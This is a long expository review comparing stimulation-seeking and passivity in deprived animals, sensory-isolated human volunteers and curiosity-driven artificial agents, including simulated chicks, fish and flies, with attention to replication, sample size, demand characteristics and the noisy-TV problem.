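Blakemore and Cooper reported in 1970 that kittens reared among stripes of one orientation had brain cells that responded mainly to that orientation. Stryker and Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975 with more objective and systematic recording and did not find the effect. They did confirm a similar effect in kittens that had worn goggles showing stripes, so the failed replication did not mean that early experience has no influence on these cells.

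Differences between kinds of animal make replication harder still. Fox and Stelzner note that dog breeds differ in how strongly isolation affects them. If a result doesn't repeat in another breed, the breeds may really differ or the original result may have been a false positive, and a handful of animals is seldom enough to tell which.

### The same faults in experiments on agents

Experiments on artificial agents avoid some of these problems, but small samples are still an issue. Several of the experiments described earlier trained each kind of agent only three times, from different random starting points. Running a trained agent through more test episodes does little to help because it doesn't increase the number of agents in the sample, just as observing one rat for longer doesn't increase the number of rats.

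The formula used for the monkeys also applies to agents. Suppose a researcher trains ten agents and tests each in 100 episodes, and any two scores from the same agent have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 episodes then provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Testing each agent in a million episodes would still leave the figure at about 20, while training ten more agents would double it.

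The problem of relative novelty also has a close counterpart in artificial agents. An agent rewarded for prediction error will receive more reward in a colourful test world if it trained among grey tiles than if it trained among coloured ones, because its model makes larger errors there. The reward measures how new the world is to that agent. Parisi and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the policy before moving it to a new environment, to see which exploration habits it had learned.

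An agent whose weights are frozen after training may fail in a new world because it doesn't recognise what it sees. The Procgen agents that did poorly on new levels could have lacked the right habits or misread unfamiliar images. Experiments on animals reared in deprived conditions have a similar problem, because the animals may do poorly in a new environment out of fear, though fear isn't involved for the agents. Changing the training world into the test world in small steps would show whether performance falls gradually or at one particular change, such as a new wall colour.

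An agent's score can be a misleading measure of exploration, as can the number of lines an animal crosses in an open field. The *Bank Heist* agent's score rose as it covered less of the maze, and Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agents could score lower in short-lived worlds without having stopped exploring. Random play can also be a misleading baseline, because an agent may beat it and still explore badly if random actions mostly undo one another.

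Other problems disappear because researchers can copy an agent and reset its world. They can put identical copies in two worlds that differ only in whether a door opens, which is impossible with animals. One copy leaves no smell for the next, nobody has to handle the agents, and a program can record every position without access to the agent's training history. Researchers can also test the same trained agent in many worlds, in any order, by restoring it to its state at the end of training before each test.

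Copying models also makes yoked experiments much easier to interpret. Schulz could compare each yoked pair of identical language models with a third copy that had no reward training. The rearing experiments rarely had an equivalent control, because every animal has to grow up in some environment.

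## What people seek under sensory deprivation

Researchers can isolate healthy adults for a few days, offer them things to see or hear, and ask them afterwards to explain their choices. This avoids the lifelong differences between groups that make rearing experiments hard to interpret. But volunteers, unlike rats, can guess what the researchers expect.

The best-known experiments began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, under the psychologist Donald Hebb. According to Zubek's Spanish-language review, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972), the team wanted to understand brainwashing and lapses of attention during monotonous work, such as watching a radar screen. They paid volunteers to lie in a soundproofed cubicle for several days, wearing cuffs that covered their hands and translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes. The volunteers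 also heard a constant low noise, so they had plenty of light and sound but almost no variety. Many later experiments used dark, silent rooms instead.

The McGill volunteers reported hallucinations and distorted vision, but the team also recorded what they chose to listen to. After 18 hours, each volunteer heard nine recorded lectures promoting belief in ghosts and extrasensory perception, and could then ask to hear them again. They asked for more repeats than people who heard the same lectures in a bare, lighted room.

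### Dull sounds in a silent room

*Stimulation Seeking Throughout Seven Days of Sensory Deprivation* (1967) describes a longer test with 60 naval volunteers. Forty lived alone in small, dark, quiet rooms for up to a week. The 20 controls also lived in the laboratory, but had lights, recreational materials and an intercom to talk to one another. For an hour on days 1, 4 and 7, the men could listen to boring stock-market reports. The isolated men listened significantly more than the controls on days 4 and 7, and the gap widened over time.

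The widening gap suggests that the desire for stimulation builds up, but the controls may also have been getting tired of the reports. They also had more appealing things to do, as pigs do when they have straw.

A US Army programme came closer to a fair comparison. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports on 176 soldiers who volunteered to spend four days alone in dark, soundproofed cubicles. Each cubicle had a bed, a toilet and liquid food. The controls lived a nearly normal life on the base and came to cubicle-like rooms for tests. In several tests, the men could pull a lever to turn a sound on or off for a few seconds. In another, they could ask to hear a recording again.

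| Sound | What the men could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner music | Turn it on | No reliable difference |
| Quiet white noise | Turn it on | No reliable difference |
| A steady tone | Turn it on | No reliable difference |
| Loud white noise | Turn it off | Isolated men kept turning it off for longer |
| A talk about Turkey | Replay it | Isolated men asked for more replays |

The music test may have missed a real difference between the groups because most men in both kept the music on for almost the whole half-hour session. Each pull brought 7.5 seconds of music, so 240 pulls filled the session. In the tone test, curiosity about the apparatus also affected the results. The researchers told the men only that "something" might happen, and many pulled the lever to find out how the equipment worked or what the researchers were doing.

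The results for loud noise were clearer. In one experiment, the researchers warned the men that they might find the noise unpleasant. Of the isolated men, 33% kept the noise off for virtually the whole session, compared with 11% of the controls. Another 17% of the isolated men never turned it off, compared with 46% of the controls. More of the isolated men than the controls said the noise irritated them.

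Each man heard a three-minute talk about Turkey that argued against his existing opinion. After two days of isolation, 58% of the men asked for more replays than the median, compared with 39% of the controls. Both groups preferred the talk that praised Turkey to the one that criticised it, so content mattered as well as the sound of a voice.

After days in silence, the soldiers wanted speech but got rid of noise. Hebb's suggestion that people seek a moderate level of stimulation does not fully explain this, because if only the amount mattered, they should have welcomed almost any sound. Many also said they wanted to be left alone until the four days were over. Meaningful sounds excited them, but they resented being reminded of the world outside, and some coped by lying quietly and trying not to think about it.

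Listeners hear white noise as a steady hiss in which nothing happens, so it is a poor equivalent of a noisy TV, even though its waveform is random. The soldiers' dislike of it is therefore weak evidence of how isolated people respond to events they can't predict.

### Random lights in the dark

Austin Jones and colleagues tested unpredictability more directly in the early 1960s. They kept volunteers in a dark, quiet room and let them press buttons to see sequences of coloured lights, which ranged from fully predictable to random. The volunteers pressed most often for the most random sequences.

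Information theory measures the unpredictability of a sequence of coloured flashes in bits per flash. If two colours are equally common and their order is random, each flash carries one bit of information. If one colour appears nine times in ten, the average falls to 0.47 bits, and if the colour never changes, it is zero. An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer the least predictable sequence, as Jones's volunteers did.

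This is the closest deprived people have come to choosing a noisy TV, but it is weaker evidence of fixation than it looks. None of the sequences taught the volunteers anything useful, and the random ones at least offered variety. An agent that prefers static to a blank wall may still leave both if it could learn something elsewhere. To test for degenerate novelty-seeking, an experimenter would have to offer something learnable alongside the random lights and see whether people kept returning to the lights.

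### Lying still and leaving early

Movement detectors on the bed springs showed that the isolated soldiers became increasingly restless in the daytime as the days went by, although they looked passive. They spent almost all their time in bed, and few of those who had planned to pass the time with physical activity did so. Some didn't eat even when they felt hungry.

Of the 176 soldiers, 65 asked to leave early, mostly because of boredom, tedium and restlessness. Among those who left early, the more restless a man was on the second day, the sooner he left (r = −0.62). In the naval experiment, 19 of the 40 isolated men asked to leave early, compared with one of the 20 controls.

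Asking to leave is also a way of seeking stimulation, and it complicates the other results. In the Army study, 27 of the 176 men asked to leave before the tests began at 48 hours, so the tests measured the desire for stimulation only in men who could tolerate going without it. In the naval study, how much the men listened on day 1 predicted who would later ask to leave. If the men who listened most left, the average for the remaining men would have fallen, and the widening gap on later days would understate the effect of isolation.

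### The panic button

McGill volunteers' reports that walls bulged and people changed size when they came out of isolation have not held up as well as the findings about what volunteers chose. Zubek lists laboratories in several countries that looked for such distortions and did not find them, even after 14 days of isolation. The Army researchers also asked isolated men and controls to describe what they saw during half an hour in the dark. Both groups reported visual sensations equally often and with equal complexity. The isolated men reported more of them afterwards, apparently because they had spent longer in the dark.

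Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, tested whether expectations alone could produce symptoms of sensory deprivation. They were studying demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer how an experimenter expects them to behave. Sensory deprivation experiments had many such cues, including medical screening, legal release forms and alarm buttons for participants who couldn't stand any more.

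Researchers kept the cues of a sensory deprivation experiment but removed the deprivation. Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with a desk, two chairs, a sandwich and iced water. They could hear voices, traffic and birds, and could pass the time by adding up columns of numbers. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked about their medical history beside a tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray". They signed a release form and learned that a doctor was nearby. The room had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm".

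The other ten met the experimenter in business clothes and learned that they were a control group for a deprivation experiment. They had no tray, form or alarm button, and could end the session by knocking on the window. Both groups heard that hallucinations, disorientation and trouble concentrating were not unusual under the conditions. All the students took tests, such as tracing a star in a mirror and judging the size of discs, on which earlier researchers had found effects of deprivation.

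The tests produced 14 scores, and the students who had seen the emergency equipment did worse, or showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation, on 13 of them. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient one-tailed threshold of 10%, compared with the 1.4 or so expected by chance. A test that combined all the scores gave P = 0.001. The students who had seen the equipment also had more symptoms, such as seeing the walls waver.

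The controls alternated between resting and adding numbers, and seemed relaxed. After the first hour, the other group became restless, did fewer sums and was sometimes completely inactive. Both groups were in the same room with the same things to do, so a person's expectations can produce passivity that looks like an effect of the environment.

The experiment's groups were small, and the experimenter who tested and interviewed the students knew which group each was in. Orne and Scheibe point out that their results don't show what real deprivation does. They recommend keeping people in severe deprivation while varying what those people expect, to show how much deprivation and expectation each contribute.

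### What expectations can explain

Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, closely repeated the procedure with ten people in each group and found no significant difference between the groups on any measure. By then, many people saw this kind of isolation as beneficial, and the participants viewed it positively. The researchers concluded that an alarm button and a release form could not override what people already believed.

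This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With ten people per group, a conventional test detects even a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. The original study was no bigger, so its result may have been partly luck.

Recent evidence suggests that such cues usually have small effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that people shifted towards the expected result by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though this varied between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found that telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not how they behaved. Neither result rules out strong effects in the older experiments, because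 signing a release form beside an emergency tray is much more alarming than reading a sentence online.

The symptoms that isolated people report are the weakest evidence, because researchers often told them what to look for. To test whether expectations could explain such reports, the Army researchers had 120 other soldiers spend half an hour in the cubicles and predict how four days there would affect them. The soldiers correctly predicted only 5 of 23 kinds of experience, such as vivid dreams or worry. But they accurately predicted how bad the isolated men's overall mood was, so expectations may have influenced general complaints more than specific ones.

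People's choices are harder to explain this way. The isolated soldiers pulled a lever for music no more reliably than the controls did, even though a man who has spent two days in the dark might guess that researchers expect him to pull it. The two groups differed most in turning off loud noise, and most men in the last noise experiment had no idea what that test was for.

The researchers had also urged the soldiers not to volunteer unless they seriously meant to stay for four days, and many who left felt guilty. Emergency cues alone didn't change how many students left early in Orne and Scheibe's four-hour sessions, where one in each group did.

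### Electric shocks in an empty room

Timothy Wilson and colleagues showed in 2014 that some people will choose an unpleasant stimulus over none at all. Participants first tried a mild electric shock, then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room, told to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could press a button to shock themselves again. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once, including one man who pressed it 190 times.

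Kieran Fox and colleagues objected to the conclusion popular accounts drew from this, that people would rather hurt themselves than think. Participants in the wider set of experiments had rated their time alone near the middle of the scale, so, they argued, most had not found thinking especially unpleasant. People who press a button once or twice may also be curious rather than desperate for stimulation. And like the panic button, a shock button in an otherwise empty room suggests that the experimenter expects someone to use it.

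The experiment also had no comparison group with something else to do, so it couldn't show that the empty room caused the shocks. Remco Havermans and colleagues made such a comparison in 2015 and found that people who watched one short film clip on repeat for an hour gave themselves more shocks than people who watched a documentary. Both groups had the same shock button, which makes monotony a more convincing cause.

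A shock that someone has already felt is neither new nor unpredictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error would soon have no reason to press the button that delivers it, but an agent rewarded for control might keep pressing. People who keep pressing may want novelty, control or a strong sensation, and the number of shocks they give themselves doesn't show which.

### Searching among random pictures

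In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment much closer to the television with a remote control. Participants saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three discs to move to another. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and wrong turns led to two trap pictures, from which people had to return to the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to a random picture from a set of 50. From any picture in that set, two discs led to another random picture from the set, and the third always led back to the path.

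The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach any goal five times. They did not know that they would each almost certainly find only one, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million per attempt. The goal they could realistically find was worth 2 francs for some participants, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. The analysis covered 57 people.

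People whose goal was worth 2 francs spent the most time among the random pictures, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. They had some reason to search, since they knew better goals existed and the 50 changing pictures were an obvious place to look. Those who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing more to gain and spent less time there, but some still went back. Most participants could draw the main links of the route afterwards, so getting lost doesn't explain these detours.

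The researchers compared four models of the participants' choices. The model that rewarded visits to rarely seen pictures fitted best, ahead of models that rewarded information gain, surprise or only the money. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), a forerunner of this experiment, also found that seeking novelty explained people's searches better than seeking surprise did.

The random part attracts an agent that seeks rare states because the agent's visits there are spread over 50 pictures. In 500 random steps, it sees each picture only about ten times, while it passes the same few pictures on the path in every round. The attraction might therefore fade with much longer exposure, unlike the attraction of surprise, but five rounds are too few to tell.

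The group that had found the best goal showed degenerate novelty-seeking most clearly, and the analysis may understate the effect. The researchers excluded three of the group's 20 people for taking more than three times the group's average number of actions in the later rounds, which they read as inattention. Some of those three may have been the people most attracted to the random pictures.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their task to switching channels or scrolling through social media, where each action brings something new, rather than to passively watching static. They also describe their model as a summary of behaviour that may not match how people decide.

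### Choosing what to learn

The random pictures were tested against money, but not against anything else worth learning. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) added that comparison in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. In an online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters preferred. The monsters' appearance predicted the answer in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, but the answer was random in the fourth. After trying every family, participants made 250 guesses, choosing a family before each one.

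About half the participants were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The others could choose as they liked.

| Family | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Middle rule | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest rule | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People with no instruction to learn chose the random family about as often as chance (25%). Those told to learn chose it more often than any other family. Someone who is right only half the time can easily believe there is still a rule to discover. The instruction probably encouraged this belief, since asking people to learn about all four families implies that all four can be learned.

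Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w_PC·PC + w_LP·LP

PC is the proportion of correct answers in the last 15 guesses about that family, and LP, or learning progress, is the change in that proportion between the earlier and later guesses. The weights differ from person to person. A negative w_PC means the person prefers families where they make more mistakes, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error would. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of those told to learn and 74% of those free to choose.

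Among participants whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out their own mistakes. The second group also chose the random family more often. That difference in choices partly results from the method, because the groups were based on weights fitted to those same choices. The difference in mastery is more informative, though people who learn quickly may also find progress easier to notice.

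Learning progress measured over so few guesses can also mislead. If each part covers about half of the 15 guesses, luck alone gives the apparent change in a random family a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. A person could easily mistake a lucky run for progress and keep going.

*The Curious U* (2025) notes that the learning-progress theory has no single agreed mechanism, so a good fit for this formula supports one version of the theory. Novelty may matter too. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) treats learning progress and novelty as separate influences on what people explore.

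Neither the picture search nor the monster game deprived people of stimulation first, so they don't show whether boredom makes random outcomes more attractive. They also can't show whether people would have stopped exploring altogether. The monster game required 250 guesses, so a participant who had lost interest still had to choose a family.

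## Chicks and artificial agents raised in the same bare chamber

The experiments described so far studied people, animals and agents in different environments, so if a caged mink and a curious agent behave differently, the cause could be the learner or its surroundings. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) matched the surroundings. They used a video-game engine to copy the nearly empty chamber in which chicks had been raised for an earlier experiment, then trained curious agents inside it.

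### One rocking object

Chicks can walk on their first day, so researchers can raise them without a mother and control every object they see. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in white chambers. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that such chambers measure 66 by 42 by 69 centimetres and always contain food and water. The food is grain because a heap of it has no fixed shape and so doesn't behave like an object.

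Two opposite walls of the chamber were screens. For the first week, one of them showed a single virtual object that rocked through 60 degrees and back every six seconds. The object switched walls every two hours, according to the fuller account in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Two possible objects, each shown from the front or the side, made four rearing conditions.

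Young chicks imprint, which means they quickly form a lasting attachment to something they see early in life, normally their mother. In the second week, the researchers tested whether the chicks had imprinted on the object by showing it on one screen and leaving the other blank. To test recognition, they showed the object opposite an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the range in which the chick had seen its own. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up with.

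Each agent had a simple body with a forward-facing camera, and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. Its only reward came from one of three kinds of curiosity: inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation, or contrastive curiosity, which rewards images that differ from earlier ones in a learned set of features. There were 26 agents for each reward in each rearing condition, and 312 in all. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, starting every episode at a random place in the chamber. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agents as they had tested the chicks.

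The table shows the results of the imprinting test, in which a subject with no preference would score 50%.

| Subjects | Average time by the object | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks | 88% | 7 points |
| Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity | 67% | 15 points |
| Agents with random network distillation | 59% | 16 points |
| Agents with contrastive curiosity | 50% | 15 points |
| All agents | 59% | 17 points |

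Every chick imprinted, and even the least attached chick spent 72% of the time near the object. Only 37% of the agents imprinted. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks preferred the familiar object across the new viewpoints, compared with 5% of the agents. The unfamiliar object was preferred by 21% of the agents, apparently because it looked more like what they had seen in training.

Agents with the same design, raised in the same chamber, had very different imprinting scores. The standard error for a typical agent's score was only about 7 points, so measurement error can't account for most of the spread. The 50% average for contrastive curiosity therefore probably includes some agents that preferred the object and others that preferred the blank wall.

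Pak and colleagues suggest that producing such similar outcomes in different individuals is a core feature of biological intelligence. But the agents started with random weights, while the chicks started with brains shaped by natural selection. The wider spread among agents may reflect these starting points more than how they learned.

### Attachment or attraction to change

The object was the only thing in the chamber that moved, so an agent that stayed near it may have been attracted to change in general rather than attached to that object. The imprinting test can't distinguish these explanations, because the alternative to the object was a blank wall.

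The rocking may also have been less predictable to an agent than to a chick. A single image of the object halfway through its swing doesn't show which way it is turning, and Pak and colleagues don't describe any memory in their agents' networks. If an agent saw only one image at a time, its forward model would keep making errors about the next one, however regular the rocking was, and the object would act as a mild noisy TV. Inverse-dynamics features should filter out some of this, since the agent's actions don't cause the rocking. But the object was also the clearest landmark in a white room, and its position in the camera image shows which way the agent has turned, so the features probably recorded it anyway.

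The recognition test is more informative about attachment because both objects rocked. An agent attracted to anything that moves should have no preference between them, and about three quarters had no consistent preference. The 21% that preferred the unfamiliar object had evidently learned something about how their own object looked. But the agents may have been poor at telling the objects apart, so having no preference doesn't prove that they weren't attached.

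Freezing the agents' weights further complicates the comparison. Pak and colleagues did this to imitate the end of the period in which chicks can imprint. But a chick past that age can still get hungry, lose interest or learn during a test. A frozen agent only follows the policy that curiosity had produced by the end of training, so the test measures a habit. The agents might have left the object if they had kept learning.

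The researchers also didn't raise any chicks or agents in a richer chamber, so the experiment can't show what the bareness caused. The agents might have imprinted just as rarely in a room full of objects. A separate experiment, reported in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, varied what chicks saw. Some grew up with an object that had surfaces and others with a line drawing of it. The chicks learned to recognise the objects with surfaces but not the drawings. Raising agents in the same two conditions would show whether they also depend on seeing surfaces.

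### Better networks and more training

The bare chamber contained enough information for the task. To test whether the agents did poorly because they couldn't see well enough, Pandey and colleagues recorded 10,000 images from each rearing condition as a virtual agent moved around the chamber, then trained networks on those images alone. The networks learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints.

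However, these networks had an easier task than the agents. The researchers chose movements that covered the range of views a chick could get, whereas a curious agent has to collect its own views and may spend much of its time facing a wall. The researchers also used labelled images to train a simple classifier to read the object's identity from each network, but the agents received no labels and no indication that the object's identity mattered.

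In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) tested larger networks on a harder problem. Chicks grew up with one rotating object on one patterned background, then had to recognise it on other backgrounds. The chicks spent 84% of their time near the object in the imprinting test and recognised it on every combination of backgrounds.

At each step, the agents in this experiment received a reward equal to the share of their view that the object filled, so an object covering a quarter of the view earned 0.25. Of the 30 agents of each main design, 26 to 30 learned to approach the object. This shows that an agent can learn to approach an object when it is rewarded for doing so. Because these agents were not driven by curiosity, the experiment does not show that curiosity would lead to the same behavior.

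None of the agents learned to recognise the object independently of its background, although the chicks did after seeing the same object and background together. Garimella and colleagues tried deeper visual networks, a memory, processing modelled on the retina, and ten times as much training. They also tried visual networks that other researchers had trained on huge collections of images and video. Parts of those networks did separate the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents struggled to work out which features to use. The reward did little to encourage this, because the object and background always appeared together in training and an agent earned as much by heading for the background as by heading for the object.

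### Fish raised in company

The same laboratory got results closer to animal behaviour when it gave curious agents companions. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised four orange virtual fish in one white tank and four blue ones in another, with inverse-dynamics curiosity as their only reward. After a million steps, the researchers froze the weights and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the shoal of their own group's colour. Real zebrafish also prefer the colour they grew up with, whatever their own colour.

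Movement can't explain this preference, because both shoals swam the same way. Curious agents can evidently become attached to what they saw in training, at least when they only have to recognise a colour. But individuals again varied widely. Five spent more than 90% of their time with the familiar colour, while the other three spent only 55% to 63%. The eight fish also came from two tanks, so they were not eight independent tests.

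McGraw and colleagues attribute the preference to the other fish being the most unpredictable things in the tank. In their account, a curious agent learned to follow them, and freezing its weights turned this novelty-seeking into a lasting habit that looks like attachment. They point out that if learning never stopped, the agents would keep seeking unpredictable experiences and would probably not come to prefer familiar companions. In *BI 173 Justin Wood*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, one of the researchers suggests that AI could learn from such critical periods, in which one stage of learning ends and becomes the foundation for the next.

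The fish did better than the chick agents, perhaps because companions that are themselves learning remain unpredictable for longer than a rocking object, but the two experiments also differed in the agents' bodies and the test. In a more recent talk from the programme, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Wood (2026) argues that perception and cognition can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks control specialised bodies. None of the follow-ups described here shows agents with curiosity alone imprinting as reliably as chicks in the original chamber.

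### When swimming stops working

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) compares passivity in agents and animals. It uses recordings of larval zebrafish that researchers had held in place in front of moving stripes, which made it look as though a current was carrying the fish backwards. Normally a fish can swim to hold its position, but here swimming had no effect on what it saw. The fish alternated between struggling and giving up for a while.

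Keller and colleagues put virtual fish in the same situation, with a small penalty for effort. Agents with standard rewards, including prediction error, ensemble disagreement and a form of learning progress, changed strategy for a time but eventually became constantly active or constantly passive. To reproduce the alternation, the researchers gave an agent two predictive models. One had learned in water where swimming worked and then stayed fixed. The other kept learning in the present situation. The reward was

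r_t = |ε̂_t − ε_t|

where ε_t is the disagreement between the two models and ε̂_t is its running average. Suppose the disagreement is 1 when the agent swims, because the old model expects the view to change, and 0 when it rests. After a long struggle, the running average is close to 1, so more swimming earns almost nothing and resting earns almost 1. As the agent rests, the average falls towards 0 and swimming becomes worthwhile again.

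Agents with this reward switched between activity and passivity as the real fish did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Keller and colleagues chose a reward for change in either direction specifically to encourage switching. The formula also predicts that an agent would have no reason to switch if its old model had come from a tank where swimming never worked, because the old and new models would agree. Testing fish reared without any control over their position would show whether they also fail to switch.

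### Flies walking in the dark

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, training virtual fruit flies on 20 intrinsic rewards. Each agent chose among seven movements, such as walking forwards, turning or grooming, and trained for 50 million decisions in arenas with smells and obstacles. Only the test environment was bare. After training, the researchers froze the policies and tested the agents on a floating ball, with no light or smell, to match recordings of nine real flies.

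Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that, in at least some runs, never turned or turned only one way. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart, gave the best overall match. Some flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's skills covered a similarly wide range. Each of its nine runs used one skill throughout, which encourages differences between runs. But an untrained version on the same schedule varied much less, so the reward must have contributed to the variation.

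The measure affects which reward looks best. The researchers tried to predict a turn's direction about ten seconds ahead, from internal activity and from earlier movement.

| Subject | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Kutscher and colleagues favour DIAYN partly because the ratio between its two figures is about 1.10, the same as in flies. However, Never Give Up's two figures are each closer to those of flies.

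### When an animal result says something about an agent

An inference from animals to agents, or the other way round, needs three things in common: the manipulation, the measure and the objective.

Pak and colleagues matched the chamber for chicks and agents but didn't vary it. Comparing how the two respond to bareness would require raising both in several versions of the chamber, for example with a still object, a rocking object and a collection of changing ones. If attachment changed across these versions in the same way for chicks and agents, the same feature of the environment would probably be responsible. The zebrafish experiment comes closer to this comparison because both the fish and the agents faced a situation where their actions had stopped working.

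A shared measure must also mean the same thing in chicks and agents. Time near an object could reflect attachment in a chick but attraction to movement in an agent. Adding a second moving object helps distinguish the two, as it did with the fish.

The objective is the hardest to match, because nobody can observe a chick's reward function. If an agent behaves like an animal, its reward is sufficient to produce that behaviour in that setting, but the animal may behave that way for another reason. Comparing many rewards helps by showing which ones fail. In the chick chamber, changing only the kind of curiosity raised the average from 50% to 67%, so "curious agents" is too broad a category to compare with chicks.

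Even when experimenters match all three, agents usually lack several things that animals have, most obviously a body with needs. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that real chicks have to deal with hunger, thirst and temperature, whereas their agents had a single objective. A chick that leaves its object to eat hasn't lost interest in it, and even an otherwise passive chick has to get up for food. An agent without such needs can stay passive indefinitely.

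Animals also inherit preferences. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes newborn chicks and turtles as having many weak, short-lived biases about things like sound, movement and colour, which they combine to make better choices before they have learned anything. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) showed newly hatched chicks an artificial companion of one colour, then tested them with other colours. The chicks' choices did not fit a model of an unbiased learner. Such biases could help explain why all the chicks imprinted in a chamber where most agents did not.

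Finally, Pak and colleagues moved each agent to a random place 1,000 times during training, whereas an animal's life is continuous. An agent that never took a step would still have seen the chamber from 1,000 positions, while a chick that stopped moving would have seen it from only one. Such resets can therefore hide the effects of passivity by supplying variety that an inactive animal would miss.
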